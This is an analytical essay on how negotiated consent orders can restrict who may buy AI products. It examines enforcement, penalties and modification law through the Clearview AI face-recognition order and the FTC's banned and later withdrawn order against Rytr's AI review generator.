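# Negotiated consent orders as a tool for restricting how AI capabilities are sold

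## What a consent order is and how it binds a seller

A consent order is a binding order whose terms a company has negotiated with the regulator, prosecutor or private plaintiff accusing it of breaking the law. The company accepts limits on its conduct, often pays money, and avoids a trial. Usually it admits no wrongdoing. In the United States, consent orders are used in fields as different as mergers, policing and data privacy. Google, Meta, Snap and Uber all operate under twenty-year orders from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that polices unfair and deceptive business practices, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2026).

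Some consent orders restrict what a company may sell, to whom, or for what purpose. A few already apply to AI products. Under one, Clearview AI, which sells face recognition, agreed to keep its database from most private customers. A regulator or plaintiff could seek similar restrictions on a company that sells access to a frontier model, an AI model at or near the most capable available at the time. Earlier orders offer some evidence of whether this would work, but their record is hard to interpret without knowing how the orders work legally.

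### From accusation to order

The FTC (2025) describes the usual sequence in an overview of its powers. The agency investigates, generally without telling the public, and can compel a company to produce documents, testimony and written answers. If the commissioners then have "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law, they may issue a complaint, the formal statement of charges. A company that would rather settle signs a consent agreement, in which it accepts a final order and gives up its right to challenge that order in court, without admitting liability. The FTC puts the proposed order on the public record for comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final.

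Most of the bargaining happens before outsiders see anything. In 1994, the Justice Department and the city of Hialeah, Florida, negotiated a settlement of job discrimination claims before the department sued. On June 7, the department filed its complaint and both sides asked the judge to approve the settlement and enter it as a decree. The city's police and fire unions joined the case only afterwards.

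A company that signs a consent order avoids admitting wrongdoing and tends to get milder terms than it would after losing in court, according to the IAPP's *Guide to FTC Privacy Enforcement* (2017), a handbook from a privacy professionals' association. The FTC accepts such settlements because its resources are limited and litigation is uncertain.

Where the order needs a court's approval, the judge can accept or refuse the agreement but cannot rewrite it, so the parties largely decide its terms. In July 2026 a federal judge approved a $1.5 million settlement between the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, and Elon Musk over Musk's purchase of Twitter stock. Law360's *SEC's $1.5M Musk Deal OK'd Despite Court's 'Misgivings'* reported that the judge approved it despite "significant misgivings".

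### Who can enforce it

"Consent order" here refers to several related instruments. Four of them matter for restricting sales, and they differ mainly in who can act on a breach and what that party can do.

The FTC's commissioners issue its administrative orders and its staff monitor compliance, but the agency cannot itself fine a company that violates one. It has to go to a federal district court, which sets the penalty.

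A consent decree, by contrast, comes from a court. *Explaining consent decree* (Rijo, 2026) defines it as an order whose terms the parties negotiated before a judge signed it. Disobeying it is contempt of court, so the party that obtained the decree can go back to the judge without starting a new case. However, someone has to complain, and people whom a decree protects generally cannot enforce it unless they were parties to the suit.

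A plain settlement agreement is a contract, so if the seller breaks it, the other side must sue for breach. Once a federal court has closed the original case, it can enforce the agreement only if the judge wrote its terms into an order or expressly kept jurisdiction over it. The same terms can therefore be much easier to enforce in a court order than in a plain settlement agreement.

Criminal and export settlements keep a punishment in reserve. A prosecutor may file charges and agree to hold them for a few years. If the company breaks the deal, the prosecutor resumes the case, often using facts the company admitted when it signed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, can impose a penalty and suspend part of it for a probationary period, as it did with the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. If the company commits a violation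 during that period, BIS can enforce the suspended part without first winning a new lawsuit.

It is not always clear which of these categories a settlement falls into. In November 2026 a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

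### What the parties can agree to, and whom the order binds

A judge who finds against a seller after a trial can order only the remedies that the law allows, but parties who settle can agree to more. The leading case is *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986). The Vanguards, an organisation of Black and Hispanic firefighters, had sued Cleveland over race discrimination, and the city agreed to a decree that reserved a share of promotions for minority firefighters. The firefighters' union, Local 93, objected that federal civil rights law did not let a court order promotions for people who had not themselves suffered discrimination.

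The U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that this limit on court orders did not apply to the decree. The majority reasoned that the obligations in a consent decree come from the parties' agreement, not from the law on which the plaintiffs based their complaint. A judge is therefore not necessarily barred from approving a decree broader than anything the judge could have awarded after a trial. The decree must still settle a dispute that the court has power to hear, stay within the general scope of the complaint and further the aims of the law the complaint was based on, and the parties cannot use it to authorise something illegal.

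A consent order can impose restrictions on a seller that no statute contains. A company facing charges over how it collected data could agree never to sell to a class of customers, even if those sales are otherwise lawful. But the terms can go only as far as the seller will agree, and a seller with a strong defence has little reason to accept strict ones.

The need for consent also limits whom an order can bind. The Cleveland decree did not require the union "to do or not to do anything", according to the summary of the ruling on Oyez, an online archive of Supreme Court cases. The union therefore remained free to press its own claims. Under the federal rules on injunctions, a court order covers the parties, their officers, employees and agents, and anyone else who knows of the order and acts in concert with them. FTC orders commonly use similar wording. A distributor that knowingly helps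 the seller route a product to a barred buyer is covered. A competitor with a similar product is not covered, nor is a customer who resells the product without any arrangement with the seller, so the barred buyer may be able to buy from one of them instead.

### What a breach costs

Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, does not by itself carry a fine for a first offence. Much of the value of an FTC order comes from Section 5(l), under which a company that violates a final order owes a civil penalty (a fine without a criminal conviction) for each violation. The maximum is $53,088, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations. Agencies normally raise these maximums every year with inflation, but the 2025 figure still applies because the White House budget office (OMB) cancelled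 the 2026 increase. OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* explains that a lapse in government funding had left it without price data for October 2025.

The size of the penalty depends on what counts as one violation. If a court treats every sale to a barred customer as a separate violation, a thousand sales expose the seller to about $53 million. For a continuing failure, such as never setting up a required screening programme, each day counts as a violation, which comes to at most $19.4 million a year. That sum could close a small software company, but a company with billions in revenue could treat it as a running cost, at least until the court issued an injunction, which the same section also allows.

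A seller that breaches a consent decree faces contempt proceedings. The judge can impose fines that grow until the seller obeys, make it compensate those it harmed and, for wilful defiance, punish it criminally. The complaining party must show by clear and convincing evidence that the seller broke a clear command, so vague drafting favours the seller. A judge can more easily check whether a seller broke a ban on sales to "private companies" than whether it took "reasonable care" over who buys.

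A breach can also reopen the case and lead to a stricter order. Twitter settled with the FTC in 2011 over its security practices. The agency later found that Twitter had targeted advertising using email addresses and phone numbers that people had supplied to protect their accounts. A new order in 2022 added security duties and set a new twenty-year term.

### How an order ends or changes

Since 1995, the FTC's policy has been to let its administrative orders expire after twenty years unless the government has sued over a violation in the meantime. Recent orders specify how such a suit extends the term. The order published with the FTC's *NextMed Complaint*, a case against a telehealth company, lasts twenty years from the date it was issued or from the latest federal court complaint alleging a violation, whichever is later. Provisions with shorter terms still expire on schedule. The policy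 does not cover orders that the FTC obtains from a court, which do not expire automatically.

The FTC's default term of twenty years is long by the standards of other US agencies. About 86% of the orders the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued between May 2023 and May 2025 will end after five years, according to Bloomberg Law's *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026), an opinion piece that argues for shorter terms. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has put the default under review. He told MLex that many orders issued during his chairmanship already depart from it, and that the length should fit the offence and the risk of a repeat.

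An agency can also end its own order early. After Exxon Mobil bought the oil producer Pioneer, Exxon settled the FTC's antitrust charges by agreeing, among other things, not to appoint Pioneer's founder, Scott Sheffield, to its board. The FTC's *Order Denying Petition to Reopen* records that the commissioners made the consent order final on January 16, 2025, by three votes to two. Two months later, Sheffield petitioned to undo it. The commission, whose membership had changed, held that he had no standing to ask but set the order aside anyway, by three votes to none. The FTC said that the original complaint was deficient and that keeping the restriction would have damaged the agency's credibility.

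X Corp., formerly Twitter, hopes for similar treatment. In May 2026 it asked the FTC to cancel the 2022 order or let it expire at the end of 2026. According to the FTC's (2026) request for public comment, the company's reasons include that everyone responsible for the old failures has left, that compliance is costly, and that the US needs to advance its leadership in artificial intelligence.

A judge must agree to any change in a consent decree, under a standard the U.S. Supreme Court set in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992). Boston officials had agreed to build a new jail with one inmate per cell, but as the number of inmates grew, the sheriff asked to put two in many of the cells. The Court held that a party seeking a modification must show a significant change in facts or law and propose terms "suitably tailored" to that change. New facts may suffice if they make compliance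 substantially more onerous or if unforeseen obstacles make the decree unworkable. A party that anticipated the change when it signed will ordinarily fail. A seller that accepted a customer restriction in a growing market would therefore struggle to get it modified because the market had grown.

*Rufo* concerned the reform of a public institution, and Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found lower courts divided over whether it also governed decrees against businesses. A recent case suggests that courts now apply the test with some rigor in commercial matters. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $300 million to settle claims that it had violated children's privacy law, plus $100 million if a court ended a 2019 consent decree against its predecessor, Musical.ly. Both sides wanted the decree ended, but Shepardson (2026), in *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy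 settlement*, reported that Judge George Wu of the federal court in Los Angeles was unpersuaded. Without more detail, Wu could not tell whether ending the decree was suitably tailored to the claimed change in circumstances.

On September 21 Wu confirmed that a request from the Justice Department was not reason enough to end the decree, according to Law360's *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*. Accounts differ on how much of the settlement Wu rejected. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that the judge rejected the whole $400 million settlement, while Law360 mentions only the refusal to end the decree. Either way, the court decree survived a joint request from the government and the company, whereas in Exxon a change of commissioners was enough to remove an agency order within its first year.

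### Kinds of sales restriction

The terms that limit sales fall into five kinds, and many orders combine several of them:

- A customer restriction names the buyers whom the seller may not supply, like Clearview's promise about private customers.
- A use restriction rules out a purpose: a data broker might remain free to sell location records for traffic planning but not for following individuals.
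- A ban on a product takes it off the market altogether, as the FTC did with a review-writing tool from the AI company Rytr before withdrawing the order.
- A duty to screen customers obliges the seller to check who a buyer is and what the buyer wants, which the FTC required of the data broker ChoicePoint.
- A technical limit changes what the product can do, as when Meta agreed to alter the system that chose which users saw housing advertisements.

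The restrictions in a consent order differ in how easily an outsider can spot a breach. Anyone can see whether a banned product is still on sale. Checking a customer restriction requires access to the seller's customer list and some confidence that the names on it are real. Screening leaves files that an inspector can sample, although even a complete file may contain a customer's lies. Checking a technical limit requires someone able to test the system. Use restrictions are the hardest to check because the forbidden act takes place after the sale, on the buyer's premises.

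The same questions therefore apply to each case: what exactly the order restricted, whether the seller complied, who could have seen a breach, what happened when one came to light, and whether the seller would have changed anyway. If a company promises to stop something that it has already stopped or that is no longer profitable, the order deserves little credit for the result, even if the company fully complies.

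The lack of a public violation is weak evidence that a seller is complying with its consent order. The FTC states that it monitors all its orders, but its investigations are generally non-public, so an outsider cannot tell a compliant seller from one whose breach nobody has found or one already under investigation. Twitter had been under an order since 2011, and its misuse of phone numbers and email addresses became public when the company admitted it in 2019, according to *Letter to FTC on X petition* from Senator Markey's office, which opposes releasing X from the order. Until then, Twitter's public record on this point looked the same as that of a fully compliant company.

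Kelley Drye's *FTC Consumer Protection Orders* reports that violations generally occur within the first few years of an order. It summarizes a white paper by two of the law firm's attorneys, who want shorter terms. The claim may be true of when breaches begin, but any count includes only the breaches that were discovered, and discovery can take much longer. Under a five-year term, Twitter's order would have expired in 2016, three years before the admission.

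## Clearview AI: a face-recognition seller barred from private customers

Clearview AI sells a search engine for faces, which Judge Hamilton (2026) described in *In re Clearview AI*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Chicago. The company copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a "facial vector", a numerical description of its geometry. A customer submits a picture of an unidentified person and gets back the other photographs of that person in the database, with links to the sites they came from. The results can reveal the person's name, friendships, religion or politics. Since May 2022 a consent decree has limited who in the United States may use this database, and it is the closest precedent for a court order on who may buy an AI product.

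### From lawsuit to order

Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in surveillance footage. In January 2020 the New York Times exposed the business, and lawsuits followed. On May 28 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), its Illinois branch and four other groups sued in an Illinois state court. One group works with survivors of sexual assault and another with sex workers, who can be in danger if strangers can identify them by their faces. The complaint, ACLU (2020), accused Clearview of secretly capturing the biometric identifiers of millions of Illinois residents.

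The groups sued under the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), a 2008 Illinois law. It requires private companies to notify people and get their written consent before collecting their fingerprints, faceprints or similar data. People whose rights are violated can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, and can ask for an injunction. The groups asked only for an injunction. According to the ACLU's page on the case, they wanted Clearview to delete the faceprints it had taken from Illinois residents without consent and to stop collecting new ones unless it followed BIPA.

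In August 2021, the Illinois court rejected Clearview's arguments that the court had no jurisdiction over the company and that the complaint was legally insufficient. The two sides signed a settlement on May 4, 2022 and filed it on May 9, and Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson entered the order on May 11. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing. Although the plaintiffs had sued mainly over the collection of faces, the settlement mostly limited whom Clearview could sell to.

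### Whom Clearview may not supply

The Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc.* contains four customer restrictions, all covering both free and paid access.

| Barred customer | Area | Ends | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies and individuals | United States | No fixed date | Access that BIPA allows; contractors working for government agencies |
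| Government employees acting outside their official capacity | United States | No fixed date | None |
| Illinois state and local agencies, including police, and their contractors | Illinois | May 11, 2027 | None |
| Private companies located in Illinois | Illinois | May 11, 2027 | None, even where BIPA would allow the sale |

The words "paid or free" matter because Clearview had often given its product away. Plaintiffs in the later class actions alleged that it once opened the database to political allies, including members of Congress. It also offered free trial accounts to individual police officers without their employers' knowledge. Clearview agreed to end these trials under the second restriction in the table, according to the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies*.

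The national ban on private customers has two exceptions taken from BIPA, which the order cites as 740 ILCS 14/25 and 14/15. Section 25 exempts certain organisations and activities from the law, including financial institutions and contractors working for state and local government. Clearview could therefore sell access to a bank in Ohio without breaching the order, but not to a bank in Chicago until May 2027. Section 15 contains BIPA's ordinary duties, including notice, written consent and a public policy on how long the company keeps the data. Clearview could sell to a shop if it met these duties, but it could hardly obtain written consent from everyone behind the more than 10 billion faceprints it held in 2022, so this exception is of little use for the existing database.

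The order restricts access to the database but not to the matching software. Clearview's chief executive at the time, Hoan Ton-That, said the company would keep supplying its algorithm to commercial customers without the database and with the consent of the people concerned, according to Security Management's *Settlement Would Restrict Database Sales, But Not Impact Clearview AI's Overall Business*. An airline could use such software to compare a passenger's face with a photograph the passenger had supplied. Most of the harm the plaintiffs feared came from the database, which lets a user identify a stranger, so leaving the algorithm out made sense. Clearview can therefore have private customers without breaching the order, and an outsider who learned of one would have to find out which product it had bought to tell whether Clearview had complied.

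The "permanent" ban is also conditional. It no longer applies if a material change in BIPA or any other federal, state or local law would allow Clearview to supply private customers. Clearview may then ask the court to dissolve the ban, and the plaintiffs may oppose the request. The wording is unclear on whether the ban would lapse by itself or only once a judge agreed. Either way, the parties agreed in advance that such a change in the law would be reason enough to end the ban, which gives Clearview a route that the usual test for modifying a decree does not offer.

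Illinois has amended BIPA since then, but the change doesn't trigger this clause because it didn't affect who may receive biometric data. The 2024 amendment limited damages to one recovery per person instead of one for every scan, and the federal appeals court in Chicago applied it to pending cases in April 2026, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

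The settlement did little to shrink Clearview's database. Under the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release*, Clearview promised to delete the facial vectors it had made before it stopped supplying private customers, once it no longer had to preserve them as evidence in other cases. But the plaintiffs acknowledged that Clearview would re-create the vectors, or already had, while it worked only for government and was therefore exempt from BIPA. By July 2026 the database held 70 billion images, according to Biometric Update's *Judge orders disclosure of Clearview AI role in DC facial recognition arrest*.

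Illinois residents can submit a photograph through an online form, and Clearview must then block search results that include them, even for police users elsewhere. Until May 2027, Clearview must also filter out photographs whose location data place them in Illinois. Both duties apply only "to the best of Clearview's ability", and the filter does not catch photographs without location data.

### Who could detect and punish a breach

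Neither the order nor the settlement requires Clearview to report on its customers, gives anyone the right to audit its records, or appoints a monitor. Clearview paid $250,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs and $50,000 for advertisements about the opt-out form, but nothing for later compliance checks.

Plaintiffs in a separate federal class action against Clearview had asked for more. In 2021 they asked the judge to appoint a special master, an official who would verify that the company obeyed an injunction. They called Clearview's claims of reform unreliable, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview biometric data privacy lawsuit plaintiffs file for preliminary injunction*. The parties later agreed to a settlement with a master who could inspect the company's books, but the master's job was to get money for the class. The appeals court vacated the settlement in July 2026 because nobody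 had separately represented the class members who stood to receive least.

Only the six organisations that sued can ask the court to enforce the 2022 order. Any of them can act alone, and Clearview waived the right to argue that they lack standing. Because the judge kept jurisdiction, they can file a motion in the original case instead of starting a new one. If a store identified a shopper through Clearview in breach of the ban, the shopper would have to persuade one of the six to act or sue separately under another law.

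The plaintiffs also promised not to sue Clearview again over the business practices they had complained of, but only while it complies with the settlement. A breach would therefore expose its whole method of collecting faces to a new suit by the same plaintiffs, on top of any contempt fine.

Private enforcement has an advantage over agency enforcement because elections don't change who controls the order. New FTC commissioners set aside the Exxon order within a year, but no election can replace the ACLU as the party that controls the Clearview order. The ACLU's leaders have kept working on the issue and would probably welcome a good enforcement case. However, they have less access to information than the FTC, which can compel a company to hand over documents before filing a case. The ACLU would need enough evidence to persuade a judge to open Clearview's files. Government contracts often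 appear in public procurement records, but private sales need not be made public, so outsiders are least likely to notice sales to the customers the order bars. They would most likely discover one through an employee's leak, a reporter's investigation or documents from another lawsuit.

### The record from 2022 to 2026

The public record contains no sign that Clearview has broken the order. Hamilton wrote that since the ACLU settlement, "at the latest", Clearview's customers have included only federal and state agencies and their contractors. This statement is in the opinion's background section, and the appeals court did not test it. But the class members who appealed wanted to stop Clearview's practices, so they had good reason to look for illegal ones. According to the opinion, they identified no statute that its current practices clearly violate.

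There is also no sign that the plaintiffs have gone back to court. As of December 2026, the ACLU's list of filings ended with the order of May 11, 2022. The entry for *ACLU v Clearview AI, Inc* (2021) in DAIL, George Washington University's database of AI litigation, ends with the same order. Neither source is the court's docket, so a minor filing could be missing. But an accusation that Clearview was selling to private companies again would have been major news, and the ACLU would have had good reason to publicise it.

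This makes a large, open return to private sales very unlikely. It does much less to rule out a few quiet accounts, or a contractor using its government login for a private client. Another Illinois case suggests that such breaches can stay hidden until an official investigates. In August 2025, after an audit, the Illinois Secretary of State's office concluded that Flock Safety, which sells licence-plate cameras to police, had broken state law by giving federal border officers access to Illinois data. Capitol News Illinois reported that Flock admitted its compliance protocols had been too weak, though it disputed the legal conclusion. The Clearview order gives no official comparable authority to investigate.

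Illinois police may be able to use the database indirectly, through federal agencies. In March 2026, Chicago detectives investigating the murder of an 18-year-old student sent video images of the gunman to US Customs and Border Protection, which returned the name of a matching candidate (Hecke, 2026). The agency has had a contract with Clearview, but the arrest report, as Hecke describes it, does not name the system used, and federal agencies have other face-recognition tools. Even if the system was Clearview's, the search probably did not breach the order, which forbids Clearview to grant access to Illinois agencies but expressly lets it serve federal ones. The order does not forbid a federal officer to run a search for Illinois police as a favour, and it places no duty on the Chicago police.

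Police elsewhere have used the same route around local rules, and in these cases the reports do name Clearview:

- Austin, Texas, bars its employees from using face recognition. Its police made 13 requests to a neighbouring force for help with face matching, and some led to arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition asking others*. The police in Leander, a suburb, have access to Clearview.
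- A New York detective got a Clearview search through a fire marshal, although police rules forbade searches outside an approved set of photographs. A judge dismissed the criminal case, as Biometric Update's *Unlawful use of facial recognition by police erodes public trust in biometrics* reported.
- In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, a shared intelligence centre ran 975 searches for 158 police agencies in nearly six months. Officials refused to tell News 5 Cleveland's *Northeast Ohio police lean more on facial recognition technology* which agencies they were.

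The Austin and New York rules bound the police, not Clearview, so neither case involved a breach by the company. But the cases show that a customer restriction can fail even when the seller obeys it, because a permitted customer can pass on the results. The Ohio centre's refusal shows that such sharing is hard to trace. Clearview could perhaps detect it by checking on whose behalf its users search, but the order does not require that.

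### Whether Clearview would have stopped anyway

Clearview's lawyers presented the settlement as a formality. Lee Wolosky called it a "huge win" and said the company would not change its business model. Floyd Abrams said the settlement did not bar the company "from any conduct in which it engages at the present time", according to Biometric Update's *Clearview settles biometric data privacy lawsuit with ACLU*.

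The settlement's text largely supports them. The deletion clause refers to the time before Clearview "ceased providing or selling access" to private customers, so both sides accepted that the sales had already ended. By 2021, Clearview was saying in the class action that it served only law enforcement. The order therefore did not stop the private sales. Litigation and publicity may well have stopped them. The ACLU's suit contributed to that pressure, but it was one of many, and its share of the credit is impossible to measure.

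The order made it harder for Clearview to resume selling to private customers, whereas the company could have reversed a voluntary policy whenever it liked. There is some evidence that it might have wanted to. In 2021, the class plaintiffs pointed to a Clearview patent filing that described a commercial application. Security Management reported in 2022 that the company had been exploring sales to private customers but had not begun them, which must refer to a new venture because Clearview had supplied private companies before.

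Since then Clearview has had less reason to sell to the customers the order bars. Ton-That had said early in 2022 that the company would concentrate on federal agencies that year, according to The Record's *Clearview AI agrees to block US commercial access* (2022). The two co-chief executives who replaced him in February 2025 have also said they want to expand its federal business. So four and a half years without a known breach is weak evidence that such an order can restrain a seller whose best customers are the ones it may not sell to.

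The two sides disagree on whether the order had any immediate effect. The ACLU said Clearview "will end its practice" of giving trial accounts to individual officers, which implies that the practice was still going on in May 2022, while Abrams's statement implies that it was not. If the ACLU was right, the end of these trial accounts is the clearest case of the order changing what Clearview did.

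### The government market

The other main objection is that the order did not restrict sales to Clearview's most important customers. Outside Illinois it can sell to any public agency, and federal agencies can buy even within the state. Sales to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports immigrants, have grown quickly. In September 2024 ICE signed a purchase order with a ceiling of about $1.1 million. A year later it awarded a follow-on contract worth up to $9.2 million, with $3.75 million committed at the start, according to Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy*. That award coincided with a large immigration operation in the Chicago area, where federal agents could use a tool that the order kept from the city's own police, a contrast noted in the Chicago Sun-Times' *ICE has powerful facial recognition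 app Illinois cops are barred from using*.

The objection is correct about the result, but the statute is mostly the cause. BIPA does not cover government agencies, and it exempts contractors while they work for state and local government. If the ACLU had won at trial, it would have had difficulty getting an order against sales to police anywhere. By settling, it got a five-year ban on sales to Illinois police, which a court probably could not have imposed. Don Zoufal, a legal adviser to the Illinois Association of Chiefs of Police, told Security Management that the ACLU could not have achieved this by suing the Illinois government directly, and that the deal obstructed criminal investigations without doing much for privacy.

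When the ACLU announced the settlement on May 9, 2022, it presented the deal mainly as a limit on private companies. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, stressed that Clearview now had to follow Illinois's rules across the country and could no longer treat people's biometric identifiers as an "unrestricted source of profit". In Input's *Clearview AI will finally stop selling invasive tech to private companies*, he said the result vindicated states' power to protect people from corporate surveillance. Rebecca Glenberg of the Illinois branch said more modestly that the agreement "begins to ensure" compliance. These claims are fair about the settlement's scope, since the plaintiffs extended one state's law to private sales nationwide. They leave out sales to government agencies outside Illinois and the fact that the private sales had already stopped.

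The order also worked against people who wanted broader limits. When the class action over the same database settled, the deal gave class members a claim worth 23% of the company and put no new restrictions on its conduct. A bipartisan group of states objected, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). They argued that the deal was unfair without an injunction, or that it should at least let people in every state opt out. The appeals court rejected this argument but vacated the settlement on other grounds. It reasoned in part that the ACLU order had "blunted" the class's strongest claims for an injunction, because Illinois residents already had one. An earlier, narrow order can therefore make a wider one harder to get, though it does not prevent every other attempt. A separate California case, *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, is due to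 go before a jury on March 1, 2027, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits*.

### After May 2027

The two Illinois bans and the photograph filter expire on May 11, 2027. Clearview can then sell to Illinois police forces, and to private companies in Illinois that fall under BIPA's exemptions. The national ban on private customers and the opt-out form will remain. The order has no procedure for renewing the expiring terms, so the plaintiffs would need Clearview's agreement or a new law to continue them.

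The ACLU of Illinois has been trying to get such a law. House Bill 5521, which Representative Kelly Cassidy introduced in March 2026, would bar Illinois law enforcement agencies from using face recognition and most other biometric identification. Unlike the consent order, it would bind the police and stop them from getting searches through federal agencies, other governments or private companies. People could sue agencies that violated their rights, and the state attorney general could also enforce the law, according to Biometric Update's *Illinois bill would bar police use of facial recognition, biometric surveillance*.

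The bill failed to win enough support for a committee vote in March, soon after the student's murder had given police a strong example of what the technology can do. Taxay (2026), in *Stalled surveillance bill highlights tension between privacy and public safety*, reported in May that the bill's backers were no longer pushing it in that session and that it would have to wait at least another year. The ban on sales to Illinois police will probably have expired by then. Under the settlement, if Illinois restricts sales to its agencies after the ban expires, the plaintiffs may ask the court to release them from their promise not to sue, so that they can sue Clearview for breaking the new law.

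## Rytr and SpyFone: two banned products, one ban withdrawn

Clearview kept its product and gave up some customers, but in two other cases the FTC ordered a seller to stop offering a kind of product to anyone. A 2021 order banned the phone-monitoring company SpyFone and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. A 2024 order barred Rytr, a small AI company, from selling a tool that wrote customer reviews. In December 2025 the same two commissioners ruled on both orders within seventeen days. They refused to release Zuckerman from his and cancelled Rytr's.

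### The case against Rytr

Rytr sells subscriptions to an AI writing service. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, the service had 43 "use cases", each a form for producing one kind of text, such as an email or a blog post. From April 2021, one of them produced testimonials and reviews. The user chose a tone, such as "convincing" or "worried", typed a few keywords and received up to three drafts. Subscribers who paid $29 a month could generate unlimited reviews.

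The tool made up details. When a user entered only "this product" and "dog shampoo", it returned a glowing review by a dog owner whose pet was shedding less and had a shinier coat. The FTC alleged that such a review would almost certainly be false if the user posted it. According to Rytr's records, 630 subscribers had each generated more than 100 reviews, and 24 had each generated more than 10,000. One subscriber produced over 83,000 reviews of particular packing and moving services. Another produced over 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in a single month.

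The agency brought two charges under Section 5 of the FTC Act. The main charge was that Rytr had supplied the "means and instrumentalities" of deception. This doctrine goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922), in which a clothing maker sold falsely labelled garments to shops that knew the labels were false. The maker argued that it had deceived nobody, but the U.S. Supreme Court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to defraud their customers. The second charge was unfairness. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The FTC said the review tool had almost no legitimate use.

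The FTC had not previously applied the first doctrine to software that customers might misuse. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* treated the case as a warning to companies whose customers might use their products to deceive.

### What the order banned

Rytr settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC published the proposed order on September 25, 2024 and made it final on December 16, by three votes to two. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, Rytr could not market or sell any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating customer reviews or testimonials. The FTC's later announcements call this a ban on any AI service that generates reviews, but the order does not mention AI, so it would also have covered a service in which Rytr's staff wrote reviews by hand. It would have allowed a general writing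 assistant that produced a review when a user asked for one, provided Rytr did not promote it for that purpose. Truth in Advertising's *The Growing AI Conundrum* pointed out that the order did not affect Rytr's other tools.

The order was to last twenty years and required no payment or monitor. Rytr had to keep records and send the FTC a sworn compliance report after one year, and FTC staff could demand documents or pose as customers. A breach would have been easy to spot, but the ban would have done little to reduce fake reviews, because anyone who wanted to write them could have used another company's chatbot.

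Rytr had also dropped the tool before the FTC announced the case, so the order could only have prevented its return. Both dissenting commissioners noted the withdrawal, and one wrote that Rytr had offered the tool "until recently", which suggests that the company withdrew it during the investigation or the settlement talks. The investigation may therefore have led to the removal.

### The dissents

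Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, the two Republican commissioners, voted against both the complaint and the settlement. Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, argued that the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine applies only when a supplier provides something that is inherently deceptive or has no use except deception, or when it passes on false marketing claims for others to repeat. In his view, Rytr had done neither. Its tool could help an honest customer write an honest review, and the complaint did not identify any published review written with Rytr.

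Ferguson accepted that the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses can be liable, but only if it knows or has reason to know that a buyer will use the product to deceive. Without that condition, he argued, makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable under the theory. He compared the case to the Supreme Court's *Sony* ruling, which protected video recorders from copyright liability because they had substantial lawful uses. He also objected that the theory threatened free speech and that it was too early for the FTC to police AI so aggressively.

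*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (Holyoak, 2024) dealt mainly with unfairness. Holyoak found no facts to support the complaint's assumption that users posted the drafts without correcting them. A draft might even improve an honest review, since a dog owner who read the invented line about shedding might remember that their own dog's shedding had got worse and say so.

Holyoak also objected to using settlements to obtain orders that a court would probably refuse. Other companies read these settlements and change their behaviour to avoid similar charges, although no judge has tested the legal theory behind them. This criticism applies to much more than Rytr. Consent orders are useful for restricting sales because the parties can agree to terms that a court could not impose, and Holyoak regarded that freedom as a reason for restraint.

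### How the FTC withdrew the order

The order lasted one year and six days. Its withdrawal began on January 23, 2025, when the new president, Donald Trump, signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan. In the plan, published in July, the White House told the FTC to review all its final orders, consent decrees and injunctions and, where appropriate, to seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also told the agency to review investigations that had begun under the previous administration.

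By December only two of the FTC's five seats were filled. Ferguson, now chairman, and Mark Meador were both Republicans. When the commission reopens an order on its own initiative, it normally has to tell the company why and allow thirty days for an answer. Rytr waived these rights and consented to the withdrawal, so the commissioners could act at once. On December 22 they voted 2-0 to cancel the whole order. The procedure gave the groups that had supported the ban no formal opportunity to object.

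The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissents. It finds that the complaint fell outside every recognised version of the means-and-instrumentalities doctrine and did not show that anyone was likely to suffer substantial injury. The commissioners reasoned that an order that corrects no violation brings the public no benefit and therefore unduly burdens innovation. They did not estimate what the order cost Rytr or name a product that Rytr had held back, so their finding of undue burden rests on their finding that Rytr had broken no law.

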